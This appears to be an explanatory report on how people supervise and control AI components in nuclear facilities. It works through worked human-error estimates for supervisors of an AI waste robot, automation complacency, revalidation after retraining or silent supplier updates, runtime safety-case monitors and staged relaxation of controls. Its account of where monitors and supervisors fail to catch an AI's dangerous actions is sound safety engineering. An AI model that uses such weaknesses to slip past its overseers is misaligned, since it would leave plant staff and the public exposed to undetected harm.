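ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors, covers errors made before an accident, errors that start one, and errors made during one. For example, a technician may miscalibrate a sensor months before anyone needs it, an operator may cause a fault by dropping a drum, or an operator may respond wrongly to a fault already under way.

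Analysts carry out a task analysis for each human action the safety case relies on. They divide the job into steps, work out what the person has to see, decide and do at each one, and look for ways to get it wrong. They also compare the time the job takes with the time available. A walk through the real plant gives ONR more confidence than a discussion of drawings, and hazardous new work may need trials in a realistic simulator.

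Analysts can then estimate a human error probability, the chance that the person fails at the task. They include it in the fault analysis alongside the failure rates of pumps and computers. ONR gives extra scrutiny to any claim that people will fail less than once in 100,000 times in an accident sequence, even if the claim combines several actions. A dutyholder that assumes a pessimistic probability still has to do the task analysis, because it must show that the action is possible.

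### A worked example

One common method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which dates from 1985. The analyst picks a type of task with a base error probability, then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes mistakes more likely. If a condition can multiply errors by at most m, and the analyst judges that a proportion a of the full effect applies, the factor is

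1 + a(m − 1).

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They went through about 25,000 papers and abstracts, found 180 that met their criteria, and kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged. For some of these, they found no new evidence either way.

Suppose the pump that tops up a spent-fuel pond fails and an alarm sounds. The operator has two hours to start a backup pump, which takes 20 minutes according to the task analysis. Now suppose a supervisor is watching on a screen as the waste robot swings a long pipe towards the window, three metres away. At 0.3 metres a second, the pipe will reach the window in ten seconds. The supervisor needs about eight: three to notice, four to decide whether the move is a mistake, and one to press the button and let the brakes work.

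The table uses a base error probability of 0.003 for both people. The maximum effects come from Bell and Williams, but the base figure and the proportions are illustrative.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Pond operator: proportion and factor | Robot supervisor: proportion and factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | × 17 | 0.1, so 2.6 | 0.5, so 9 |
| Shortage of time | × 11 | 0, so 1 | 0.8, so 9 |
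| Distraction | × 4 | 0.2, so 1.6 | 0, so 1 |
| Boredom | × 1.4 | 0, so 1 | 1, so 1.4 |
| **Error probability** | | **About 0.012** | **About 0.34** |

If the pond pump fails once in ten years and the operator has a 0.012 chance of failing to replace it, both failures will happen together about 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0012 times a year, or once in 800 years. The robot's supervisor misses about one dangerous swing in three.

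The analyst chooses the proportions by judgement. Choosing 0.3 for unfamiliarity and 0.5 for time pressure would give about 0.15 for the supervisor. The method cannot determine whether the supervisor misses one swing in three or one in seven, but either rate is far worse than the pond operator's one in 80.

If the arm moved at one metre a second, as in the earlier guard example, the supervisor would have three seconds to do a job that takes eight, and would almost always fail. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the NRC, warns analysts to allow time for gathering information, discussing it and getting permission, as well as for deciding. Slowing the arm down may help the supervisor more than extra training.

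With one dangerous command a week, a supervisor who missed 34% of them would let through about 18 a year. The guard in the earlier example let through one in 19 years. Adding the supervisor behind the guard would reduce this to one in 57 years, but only if the supervisor watched as closely as they would without the guard. ONR warns that people may rely on automatic protection so much that they no longer do their own part reliably, and a supervisor who has seen the guard block every dangerous command for a year may not be looking when it misses one.

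### Noticing, understanding and acting

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Supervising an autonomous system is mostly diagnosis, for which SPAR-H, an older American method, starts with an error probability of 0.01. Its starting probability for carrying out a simple action is 0.001.

Supervision works only if every step succeeds. If a supervisor notices nine in ten dangerous moves, recognises eight in ten of those as dangerous, and stops nine in ten of the ones recognised, about 65% of dangerous moves are stopped (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Stopping every recognised move would raise that only to 72%.

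The pond operator knows that a low water level is wrong and has a procedure to follow when it happens. Adelard points out that task analysis and human reliability analysis depend on this kind of detail, including clear criteria for success and failure, which AI systems usually lack. Nobody can give the robot's supervisor a list of all the bad moves, and a good plan may look like a bad one.

Adelard distinguishes between suspecting a problem, confirming an error, finding its cause, stopping the harm and correcting the system. A supervisor can stop the system on suspicion alone and investigate afterwards if stopping is always safe. But if stopping could, for example, leave a pipe balanced on a rusty can, the supervisor has to understand the system's plan first, which takes longer.

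One way to provide more time is to have a person approve each plan before the robot moves. Adelard calls this "human-in-the-loop" and considers it the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, although it may not suit rapid or high-volume decisions. The waste robot is slow enough for this, since approving its 60,000 moves a year at 30 seconds each would take 500 hours. But if there were one dangerous command a week, the supervisor would see about 1,150 acceptable plans for every dangerous one, and might start approving them without looking properly.

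An explanation from the AI helps only if it is correct and the supervisor can understand it. In March 2026 Adelard judged that, apart from some simple models, current AI could not meaningfully explain its outputs. Adelard recommended that the system keep logs and let users trace a result to the data behind it, change settings, and return to a trusted state. These tools help with an investigation after the robot has stopped, but not during a ten-second swing.

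### Trust, handover and skill

Reactor operators have good reason to trust their instruments. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that operators can memorise the logic circuits and compare one instrument with another, so they can usually tell when something is wrong. Operators have much less to check in an AI component.

People trust AI too much for several reasons, according to Adelard. They may assume that it considers everything they know, or that it handles hard cases as well as the easy ones they have watched. They may doubt their own ability at a complex task. Or the AI may have been reliable at first and then deteriorated as the waste or the cameras changed.

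Operators can also trust the system too little, particularly after false alarms. In the earlier example, the guard wrongly blocked 600 moves a year and faced 52 dangerous ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be genuine, so an operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 92% of the time. That habit would be a reasonable way to get through the work, but it would be dangerous for the safety case because the operator would also dismiss the genuine alarms.

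Handing over control creates its own hazards. The three regulators want designers to settle who recognises that a person needs to step in, how that person takes control, and when the AI may resume it. Someone who takes over the robot mid-lift has to find out what the gripper is holding and what might fall if it lets go. The heap will have changed by the time the robot resumes, so the AI also needs accurate information about what the person did.

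Adelard thinks operators can take responsibility for the AI's output only if they can do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. But people lose skills they do not use, and a company may have bought the AI to employ fewer or less skilled staff. The regulators suggest keeping a minimum qualification for AI-assisted jobs, with training in how to recognise the AI's failures, take over and restart it. A site could also have its operators sort some drums by remote control every week, which would slow the work but maintain the skill that the safety case relies on.

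### Who takes the blame

Critics say that some companies have a person supervise an AI system mainly so that somebody can take the blame. Adelard also writes that the human often acts as a "liability sink" while having to resolve problems that the AI cannot explain and that may be hard to spot.

The task analysis is a good test of whether human supervision can fairly count as a safeguard. Supervision adds safety if trials show that trained supervisors stop most dangerous moves. It adds almost none if the supervisor has three seconds to do a job that takes eight, and a procedure requiring the operator to intervene then only makes the accident look like the operator's mistake.

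In Britain the dutyholder remains legally responsible for safety, whoever operates the system. But the three regulators say that an individual may or may not be responsible for a machine's decisions, and that this could profoundly affect the licensing of reactor operators. Adelard recommends writing down each person's responsibilities for specific tasks before the system enters service. It also recommends distinguishing the duties of a role from legal and moral responsibility, and from the causes of an accident.

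### What simulator studies show

Much of the research on nuclear operators and automation comes from the Halden Project, an international programme based in Norway. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes failures in which no part of the automation is broken. The automation may act on wrong data, work outside the conditions it was designed for, or hide a fault by compensating for it.

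Suppose a controller keeps a tank full by adding up to 20 litres of water a minute. A leak starts and grows by one litre a minute every hour. The level looks normal for 20 hours, and by the time it falls, the controller has no capacity left. An operator who watched only the level would have no warning before then, whereas one who could see the pump's flow might notice the leak hours earlier.

The project's current experiments, planned to run until 2026, study how failures like this affect operators and what might help them. The team tests operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor, a type that manufacturers would build largely in a factory.

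Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes people worse at coping when it fails. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that as automation increases, operators have less mental work but respond more slowly and less accurately to unusual situations. But when Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested professional operators in realistic simulators, their results did not support the prediction that higher automation leads to worse performance when it fails. An NRC research review of adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does as conditions change, found better task performance and limited evidence that operators recognised failures more easily. A dutyholder therefore has to test for the risk that operators lose alertness, which the design of the system may reduce.

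Other experiments suggest how to run such tests. Idaho National Laboratory compared manual, intermediate, adaptable and automatic control in a simplified process simulation, and measured how well people detected and responded to failing automation. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant with four kinds of operator support, and identified some behaviour that helped predict whether people would respond correctly to alarms. Monitoring such behaviour might one day warn a site that a supervisor is no longer following events. Neither experiment measured how often a reactor operator would catch a bad decision by an AI component.

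A dutyholder would need to measure how often supervisors miss dangerous decisions by its own system, and the number of operators limits what it can show. By the formula for failure-free tests, 29 successful interventions in a row would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that supervisors miss no more than one dangerous decision in ten. A claim of no more than one in 100 would need 299. The dangerous decisions used in the tests also have to surprise the operators, who start to expect more after one or two. If each operator could give two fair trials, the weaker claim would need 15 operators and the stronger one 150, which is more than many sites could find.

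### Remote reactors and small crews

The same problem arises for microreactors, very small reactors that some companies want to run remotely or with few staff. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that supporters of small reactors often justify smaller crews by citing automation and passive safety, such as cooling by natural circulation. It adds that reliable data do not yet exist.

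The standard American rules assume a staffed control room. Under 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may handle the controls of a reactor, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A power station with a single reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on each shift. The NRC licenses each of them after a written examination and a practical test. A company that wants a smaller crew under these rules has to apply for an exemption.

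Part 53, the newer optional route, lets a company propose and justify its own staffing. In its 2024 draft, the NRC also proposed a general licence for operators of reactors that stay safe without human action. The company would examine these operators under an NRC-approved programme.

A small or distant crew is easiest to justify when the safety case relies on it for very little. If a reactor can shut down and cool itself for several days, a lost data link or an inattentive operator matters much less. But if somebody has to act within minutes, the case needs evidence that they will be available, awake and able to reach the controls.

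One person might also watch several reactors. If each of ten needed attention 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the other nine needed attention during a problem at the first would be

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09.

A storm, or a flaw in an AI system that all ten shared, could make them all need attention at once. The time of day matters too. Bell and Williams estimate that people are about 2.4 times as likely to make a mistake at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon.

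The Purdue trial showed that a controller in another state can adjust a small reactor, but it did not test whether a remote operator would notice a bad decision in time.

### What a case could claim at each level of autonomy

No regulator has set a figure for how reliably a person can supervise AI. The claims in the table follow from the calculations above and from Adelard's four levels of autonomy.

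| Level | Reasonable claim for the person | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The usual human error probability for the task | The person has other sources, and the analysis covers wrong or missing information from the AI |
| Advice | An independent check on the AI | The person has time, and a way to reach an answer without the AI |
| Limited control | Perhaps one miss in ten | A conventional alarm reveals the failure, stopping is safe, and surprise trials support the figure |
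| Full autonomy | No credit for spotting a bad move as it happens | Guards or physical limits deal with anything fast |

When an AI gives advice, it is easy to overlook the condition that the human must reach an answer independently. If an operator approves a maintenance plan after reading only the AI's summary of the records, a mistake in the summary makes both the AI and the operator's check fail. Analysts should then count the two as one failure and not multiply their probabilities.

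Even when a system is fully autonomous, the safety case can count slower human work as a safeguard. Adelard expects people overseeing highly autonomous systems mostly to review logs, look for trends and make periodic checks. It says a company may have to reduce a system's autonomy if people cannot control it adequately. At the waste cell, staff can measure each full box before it leaves the site, or work out how to free a stuck pipe after the guard has stopped the arm. The dutyholder can analyse and rehearse these tasks like any others in the plant, provided the heap is stable enough to be left in the meantime.

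## Whether the case stays valid when the system changes

A dutyholder's evidence from tests, trials and exercises with supervisors covers one version of a system doing one job in one place. Conventional plant also changes, so British companies justify each modification and review the whole safety case about every ten years. An AI-based system can diverge from its safety case much faster, sometimes without anyone modifying it.

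### Three kinds of change

The waste robot's network could change because its developers retrain it or install a supplier's new version, or because it keeps learning while it works. The network could also stay the same while the waste, the lighting or the cameras change, which is called data drift.

| Change | Example | Evidence that stops applying | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|
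| Retraining or an update | Developers add pictures of rusty cans | Test results, service record, operators' experience of the old network | The justification of guards and physical limits |
| Learning in service | The network adjusts its weights after every drum | The same evidence, over and over again | The same |
| Drift | Drums start to arrive from another building | The argument that the training and test data match the job, and any failure rate averaged over the old waste | The network's answers to inputs it has already met |

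Retraining can improve a network's average score and still undermine the safety case. Suppose a robot arm's old network mishandled ten of 1,000 test items, all rusty cans. The new one mishandles five, but four of those are cables that the old one handled correctly. A fault analysis that assumed the robot could handle cables is now wrong. Operators who learned to watch closely when the arm reaches for a rusty can may also miss its mistakes with cables.

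Drift in the inputs matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Adelard explains that engineers design a conventional program to work across the whole range in its specification, whereas a trained network tends to do best on the inputs that were most common in its training data. The safety case therefore has to state the expected mix of inputs as well as their limits. Training a network on more varied data can make it less sensitive to drift, but may also make it less accurate on everyday cases. Even a slowly degrading sensor can cause drift. The usual fix is to retrain the network, but this changes the system, so the safety case may no longer be valid.

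### Why Adelard assumes a fixed network

If the robot kept learning in service, it could adapt to slow changes in the waste and to corrections from its operators. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that the British, American and Canadian regulators listed the possibility of being "dynamically retrained" among the benefits of AI.

To justify a system that keeps learning in service, a dutyholder would have to show that every way its behaviour might change is safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases, because nobody can predict precisely how a learning network will respond to new inputs. Adelard therefore assumes in its report, unless it states otherwise, that training ends before the system enters service.

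In the earlier calculation, the robot needed at least 172 clean drums to support a limit on its dangerous commands. If the network adjusts itself after every drum, those trials tested 172 slightly different networks once each, and a different one again will handle the next drum. The results might still count as evidence if each adjustment changed the robot's behaviour only a little. But the dutyholder would need a limit on that change, and a small change in the network's weights does not guarantee a small change in what the arm does.

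Adelard allows an exception for uses in which any future behaviour would be tolerable. If the gripper's motor is too weak to crush a can, the network can change its grip in any way. The same robot's sorting decisions have no such limit, so they would still need a fixed network or a reliable check on every box.

A site can still get the benefit the regulators describe without letting the robot learn in service. It can save pictures from the robot's work, retrain a copy of the network elsewhere, test the copy and install it as a modification. The robot then improves every few months instead of after every drum, and each version stays the same long enough to test. This looks like the better arrangement for almost any nuclear use.

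### How much to check again after a change

ONR's sandbox report of April 2026 warns that both deliberate changes, such as upgrades and maintenance, and unintended ones, such as drift, can invalidate earlier claims. But it advises that "not every change requires complete revalidation" and recommends a proportionate impact assessment to determine whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, model behaviour or downstream safety functions.

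The report does not set out such an assessment in detail. For the waste robot, it might produce something like this:

| Change | What it affects | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new lamp of the same type | Inputs, slightly | The light level on the table |
| A different model of camera | Inputs and data quality | Whether the old training and test pictures still represent what the robot sees, and a new set of trials |
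| A taller box for low level waste | Later safety functions | The arm's routes, and the radiation check on full boxes |
| Retraining on rusty cans | The model's behaviour | Everything that relies on the network's decisions |

Adelard is stricter. It expects any change to the training data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation of the trained model, and says that even an update to another component can affect whether the old data are still suitable. This is compatible with the sandbox advice if the dutyholder uses the impact assessment mainly to identify changes that do not alter the network. A fixed network gives the same output for the same input, so if engineers can show that a new lamp does not change the pictures, they have also shown that it does not change the decisions. They have no comparable argument after retraining.

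After a network is retrained, engineers can run it on thousands of stored pictures and list every decision that differs from the old network's. This takes little effort and would probably reveal the trouble with cables. The other tests are still needed, because the stored pictures may not include the items that the new network handles worse.

Adelard recommends working out the cost of maintaining the safety case before building the system. A dutyholder may find that it can maintain the case only if the network and its surroundings rarely change. A robot that needs retraining and months of trials for each new building might be slower over its lifetime than remotely controlled arms.

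### Updates from a supplier

Many sites will buy their AI from contractors, who may have adapted a model from a large AI company. The dutyholder stays responsible for safety, so ONR expects it to be an "intelligent customer", able to understand how the product can fail and judge whether the product is adequate. ONR notes that few people in the nuclear industry currently have these skills.

A supplier may refuse to share its training data or detailed test results because they are commercially valuable. The dutyholder then cannot tell whether an update changed one line of ordinary code or the whole network, and has to assume it changed the whole network. Adelard notes that large models may run on the supplier's own computers, in which case the supplier might be able to replace the model without anyone on the site noticing.

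ONR wants companies to settle these matters early and to arrange for secure, traceable updates. A contract for the robot might require the supplier to give notice of any change, keep the old version available, and report failures at other customers' sites. It should also require the supplier to keep the neural network separate from the software around it, so that the site can install an urgent security fix without changing the weights.

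Moving a system to a new job raises the same questions even if the supplier changes nothing. ONR expects the dutyholder to reassess and revalidate an AI system that moves to a new use, although general lessons from the first use may speed up that work. Those lessons count for less if the new use relies more heavily on the AI's decisions.

### What an old record is worth

A dutyholder that has run the robot safely for two years will want to keep using that record as evidence when the waste changes, but it cannot count the record in full. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate partial credit for such a record using the conservative Bayesian method, which takes the worst prior consistent with what an assessor believes.

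Their example is a driverless car that has worked through one winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor wants to claim that it fails in no more than one traffic situation in 1,000. For each season, the assessor is already 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer situations and 14% of winter ones.

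After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to about 89.9%. About 120 more failure-free summer situations would have the same effect, so each summer situation adds as much confidence as roughly eight winter ones. Extending the winter record further would add less and less confidence.

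That rate applies when there are good grounds for thinking the new conditions are easier. Those grounds disappear if the robot moves to a building where more of the cans have rusted. The calculation also assumes that the system itself doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Other researchers have studied systems that change, but their results depend on some confidence that the new version is better. A retrained network may well be better on average, but the cables show why an assessor should hesitate to assume that it is no worse in the situations that matter.

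### Checking the case while the system runs

Some researchers propose a dynamic or "living" safety case, which is connected to the working system rather than relying on reviews alone. Engineers write each important assumption as something measurable, and instruments check it during operation. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the system slows down, requests help or stops.

The following two assumptions for the waste robot use invented figures. In trials, the cameras could always separate lines 2 millimetres apart, and sealed cans made up 5% of the items. At 20 items a drum, 50 drums should therefore contain about 50 cans.

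| Assumption | How the site checks it | Restrict the robot | Stop the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cameras see as clearly as they did in trials | Before each drum, a conventional program photographs a chart of fine lines in the cell | Lines 1.5 mm apart merge, so an operator approves every plan | Lines 2 mm apart merge, so the robot does not start the next drum |
| Cans are no more common than they were in trials | An operator counts the cans in a photograph of each drum's contents | 65 or more cans in 50 drums, so an operator approves every grip on a can | 80 or more cans in 50 drums, so sorting stops until engineers have reassessed the case |

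The camera check is quick, and because it happens between drums, stopping cannot leave a pipe in mid-air. The can count is slower. If cans really make up 5% of the items and arrive at random, about one batch in 50 will reach 65 by chance. The robot empties 60 batches a year, so this would cause roughly one false alarm a year. Cans from one building may also arrive together, which would cause more false alarms. If the share of cans doubles, the first full batch of the new waste will almost certainly exceed 65. But a batch takes about 33 working hours, and the guard has to handle the extra cans in the meantime.

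Ordinary operating rules also turn assumptions into limits, but the way the argument is handled after a breach is new. In the scheme that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose for their inspection robot, software marks the affected claim as "reopened". Engineers then sort the claims that depend on it into valid, invalid and uncertain, and replace the evidence in order of cost and importance to safety. If the share of cans doubled, the claim that the motor is too weak to crush a can would remain valid. The claim that there is no more than one dangerous command a week would become invalid if cans cause most of those commands. The claim that the guard stops 999 in 1,000 of those commands would be uncertain until somebody examined the new cans.

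So far this is mostly a plan. Abeywickrama and colleagues add the links to the monitors by hand and leave the monitors themselves to future work.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests the monitoring part in a simulation, using a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the system found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of about 95.7%. With that much data, one more miss would lower a standard estimate by only 0.04 of a percentage point, too little to serve as a warning. The method therefore departs from normal statistics by raising confidence in a claim slowly while the monitor finds no violations and lowering it immediately when the monitor finds one.

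That is sensible for an alarm, but the resulting number is not a failure probability that analysts could put in a fault schedule. The monitor also compares the cones the system detected with the simulator's record of the cones that are really there, and the waste cell has no equivalent record.

*CUBICS* (2026) points out that most monitors only report whether the system has broken a limit, not how likely a failure has become, and that they may not identify with certainty which conditions the system is in. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that live data can overwhelm the people and tools that maintain the argument, and that there are no common standards. These problems are smaller for one robot with a dozen well-chosen assumptions than for a general-purpose AI system.

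More seriously, a monitor can check only assumptions that somebody has written down. If nobody realised that the robot sorts cans by the colour of their lids, no instrument will monitor the lids. A living safety case is still worth having for the assumptions people know about, provided the software can only restrict the robot. Letting the software relax a limit by itself would amount to an unreviewed modification.

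### Relaxing the controls in stages

ONR's sandbox report suggests starting with stricter controls when an AI component is subject to a lot of doubt. Early operation, with arrangements to "fail safely", shows how often the component makes each kind of mistake. The dutyholder may then reduce or remove controls it can show are unnecessarily onerous. ONR gives autonomous sorting as an example.

How good the record has to be is currently mostly a matter of judgement. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of companies that test driverless vehicles, found that they use a mixture of requirements, measurements and engineering judgement to decide whether to move to the next stage, with no universal threshold. For the robot, the earlier calculations, all at 95% confidence, give a rough idea.

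| Control | Record that would support relaxing it | What the record would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every plan | About 3,500 proposals in a row with none dangerous, if the guard stays | Heaps that the robot's own bad moves would create |
| The arm moves at a third of full speed | Trials at full speed with dummy waste | Whether real waste swings or slips in the same way |
| Staff measure every full box | 299 boxes in a row with nothing misplaced, for a claim of no more than one bad box in 100 | Waste from other buildings |
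| A guard blocks dangerous commands | About 3.5 million moves without a dangerous command, or 58 years of work | Whether the waste and the network would stay the same for that long |

The guard should therefore stay. The other three controls could realistically be relaxed, but a long period without accidents is not enough to justify relaxing any of them.

### What good behaviour under strict controls shows

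A record of harm is very weak evidence of how a system behaves behind a good guard. The guard in the earlier example misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the robot gives 52 such commands a year, the chance of a year without a ruptured can is about 95%. If it gives 520, the chance is still about 59%. A year without a rupture therefore hardly helps to distinguish a robot that meets its safety case from one that is ten times worse. The guard's log makes the difference clear, because it would list about 52 blocked commands for the first robot and about 520 for the second. The dutyholder should base its decision on the dangerous commands the robot gave, including those the guard blocked.

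When a person intervenes, it is harder to establish whether the system's own decision would have been safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that a car braking without incident does not show that it needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from data logged before the intervention, and the answer depends on their model of the world. If an operator rejects the robot's plan to push a can towards the wall, the plan may have been dangerous or the best one available. To find out, engineers would need to know how the heap was resting and which cans had rusted.

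The log also needs to record the type of each error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by failing to intervene. A log that gave only the total number of errors would not show how many were failures to intervene, which are the dangerous kind. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

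Controls can also change the situations the robot meets. An operator who rejects every risky plan keeps the heap fairly stable, so 3,500 good proposals show how the robot behaves with stable heaps. Once the operator stops approving plans, one bad move can leave two cans balanced on a pipe, and the record contains nothing like that. Relaxing the control gradually would help. The robot might make two moves between approvals, then five, then empty a whole drum, so that each stage gives some experience of the longer sequences in the next.

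Salako and Muhammad describe a related method called confidence bootstrapping. The assessor makes a cautious prediction for a limited period, and the operator keeps exposure small during that period. If the system operates safely, the assessor can then make a stronger prediction. The method suits the robot if each new stage resembles the one before. It does not justify a sudden change, such as removing the operator and the speed limit on the same day.

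Relaxing a control can also remove the means of discovering that the decision was wrong. While staff measure every box, they should catch the first bad one before it leaves. If they measure one in ten at random, an average of nine bad boxes will leave before they find one. The site could keep measuring every box for longer than the figures require, or hold boxes back until a sample from the same batch has passed.

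ONR advises dutyholders to consider from the outset whether their systems are flexible enough for later adjustments. They need to be able to tighten controls as well as relax them. The old network's good record does not carry over to a retrained one, so the strict controls may have to return until the new network has its own record. A site that has reassigned its operators and dismantled its measuring station may be unable to restore them.
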